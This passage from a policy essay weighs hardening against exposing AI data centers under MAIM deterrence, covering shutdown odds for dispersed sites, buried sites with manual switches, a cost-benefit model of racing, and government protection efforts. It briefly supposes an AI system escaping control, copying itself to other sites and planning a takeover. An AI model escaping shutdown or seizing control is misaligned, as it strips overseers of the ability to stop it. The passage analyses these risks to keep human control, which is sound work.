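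Mueller observes that a state has to trade off protection against reassuring its rivals by staying vulnerable. He adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to make the state behave. China can hardly reach most American data centers with conventional missiles, so leaving them above ground may not reassure it much.

### Who could switch it off?

A state might also need to disable its own AI project if it lost control of an intelligence recursion. Measures that keep a project running through an enemy attack could also keep it running after its owner wants it to stop.

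Dispersal is the greater worry. If each site has a 99 percent chance of obeying a shutdown order, independently of the others, the chance that N sites all obey is

0.99ᴺ.

If each site independently has a 99 percent chance of responding to a shutdown command, the chance that all of them respond is 95 percent for five sites, about 61 percent for 50 and practically zero for 1,000. The owner could send people to switch off the sites that did not respond, but a system that had escaped control might by then have copied itself elsewhere. Training software that tolerates the loss of sites makes shutdown harder, because the remaining sites can keep working without the missing ones.

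A single buried site may be easier to contain than an ordinary data center. It has few entrances, and its owner knows where every cable goes. Workers could cut the fiber links and open the circuit breakers by hand. Turning off the public grid would not stop the site, because it has its own power supply, but the owner can build manual switches into the generators. Burial therefore protects a project from outsiders without necessarily weakening the owner's control, as long as people, not the AI system, operate the switches.

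Burial removes one safeguard. Under MAIM, a rival that saw a project's recursive self-improvement going wrong could disable it, even if the owner had not noticed the danger or had carried on for fear of losing the race. Once the project is deep underground, only the owner can stop it quickly. How much this matters depends on whether one trusts a government in the middle of a race to stop in time.

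Protecting society from the effects of a shutdown is different from protecting the computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the threat of an emergency shutdown might deter an AI system that was planning to take over, but only if it is credible. Some ways of containing such a system could cause catastrophic damage to society, so a government might not dare to use them. If it had to cut the power to a whole region in winter, for example, it would want to know that hospitals and heating could keep working.

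Mazarr's strategy counts both kinds of protection as resilience, but they have opposite effects on loss of control. A society that can manage without its data centers for a month can shut them down, but that preparation doesn't help if the data centers are so well protected that nobody can turn them off.

### What would each side have governments do?

Delaney lists separate policies for people who prefer MAIM and people who would rather the United States race ahead. He also lists steps both groups could support.

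| Prefer MAIM | Prefer an American race | Useful either way |
|---|---|---|
| Build data centers far from cities and bases | Harden data centers and invest in distributed training | Develop ways to verify an agreement to pause or limit AI |
| Do not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity | Reassure China that the United States does not plan to crush it | Research how to make AI systems safe and reliable |
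| Make China more aware of the risks of a race | Promise severe retaliation for attacks on AI projects | Make the American government more aware of AI risks |
| Prepare war plans for halting a rival's AI | | |

The two lists directly conflict only on protection. A government could harden its data centers and also build them in remote places, or prepare plans to attack a rival's AI while promising to retaliate for attacks on its own. The second combination would look hypocritical to China, but states have often kept such plans.

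Resilient Equilibrium takes its hardening and reassurance from the second column, although Mazarr does not want the United States to race for dominance. Delaney mentions an unusual way to make the reassurance more convincing. The United States could write rules for its AI models that forbid them from ever helping to overthrow a foreign government and require them to block attempts to build replacement models without that rule. He expects the United States to be reluctant to accept such a strict limit on itself.

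Mueller would add better tools for tracing covert attacks, which he considers desirable under any strategy. MAIM's supporters may be less keen, because they hope states will use covert sabotage instead of missiles, and a state that expects its sabotage to be traced has less reason to choose it.

#### Which outcome is worth the risk?

Delaney compares three outcomes to show why reasonable people choose different lists. MAIM could escalate to nuclear war. It could succeed, giving both countries a shared future and time to make AI safe. Or China might not attack, and the United States would reach superintelligence alone, with less time to make it safe.

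Let w be the chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war, and count that outcome as zero. Let s be the chance of making AI safe after a joint slowdown, and u the chance without one. MAIM is the better choice if

(1 − w) × s × (value of a shared future) > u × (value of an American future).

Suppose that s is 80 percent, u is 50 percent, and a shared future is worth 80 and an American one 100. MAIM is then better if the risk of nuclear war is below 22 percent. If u is only 20 percent, MAIM is better up to a risk of 69 percent. But someone who values the shared future at 60 and keeps u at 50 percent should prefer the race even if MAIM carries no risk of nuclear war.

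These numbers are invented, and the comparison somewhat favors the race because it assumes that China lets the United States win. But it shows that the choice between exposure and protection depends partly on how hard it is to make AI safe, which military analysis can't settle.

### What have governments done so far?

By late 2026, several governments had begun to treat data centers as infrastructure worth protecting. Britain designated its data infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure in September 2024, according to Barnett and Wilson's *Changing hybrid threat to data centres*. India puts data centers with sensitive workloads in a similar category. But Jain (2026) points out in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* that legal designation cannot stop a drone attack.

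American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that data centers are not their own sector among the United States' 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so no single federal agency is responsible for analyzing threats to them or leading the response to an attack. No general federal rule requires background checks for AI data center workers. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies, but none of these standards had appeared by June 2026. Congress has told the Defense Department to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

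The think tank wants data centers to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards for physical and cyber security. It estimates that the country needs at least $2 billion more for defenses by 2030, alongside $500 billion more for computing. Spending less than half a percent as much on defenses as on computing would pay for guards, cameras and better software, but few bunkers.

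For now, local police would often be the first to respond to an attack on an American data center. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that they should help plan for an attack before a site opens. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes federal requirements, such as reviews of foreign investment and controls on chip exports, that deal with foreign owners, suppliers and spies but don't protect sites against missiles.

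Russia has gone further because Ukraine is already bombing its data centers. In October 2026 its digital ministry recommended nets, jamming equipment, camouflage and underground construction, and sorted sites into strategic, economic and corporate targets, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). A Russian investment director estimated that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost, while a successful attack could destroy 87 percent of its value. On his figures, the protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than

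5 ÷ 87 ≈ 6 to 10 ÷ 87 ≈ 11 percentage points.

An owner within range of Ukrainian drones could easily expect that much benefit, but one in Ohio probably could not unless it thought a war with China was fairly likely. The UAE, like Russia, is considering underground sites.

These governments are responding to drones, spies and power failures, and nets or jammers would not stop a determined attack by the United States or China. Better cybersecurity could do more to weaken MAIM. According to the American Security Project, American officials announced in February 2024 that China had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI found about 200 compromised organizations. Any government would want to remove such intruders, but the same access could also let China shut off a data center's power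 or water without firing a missile.
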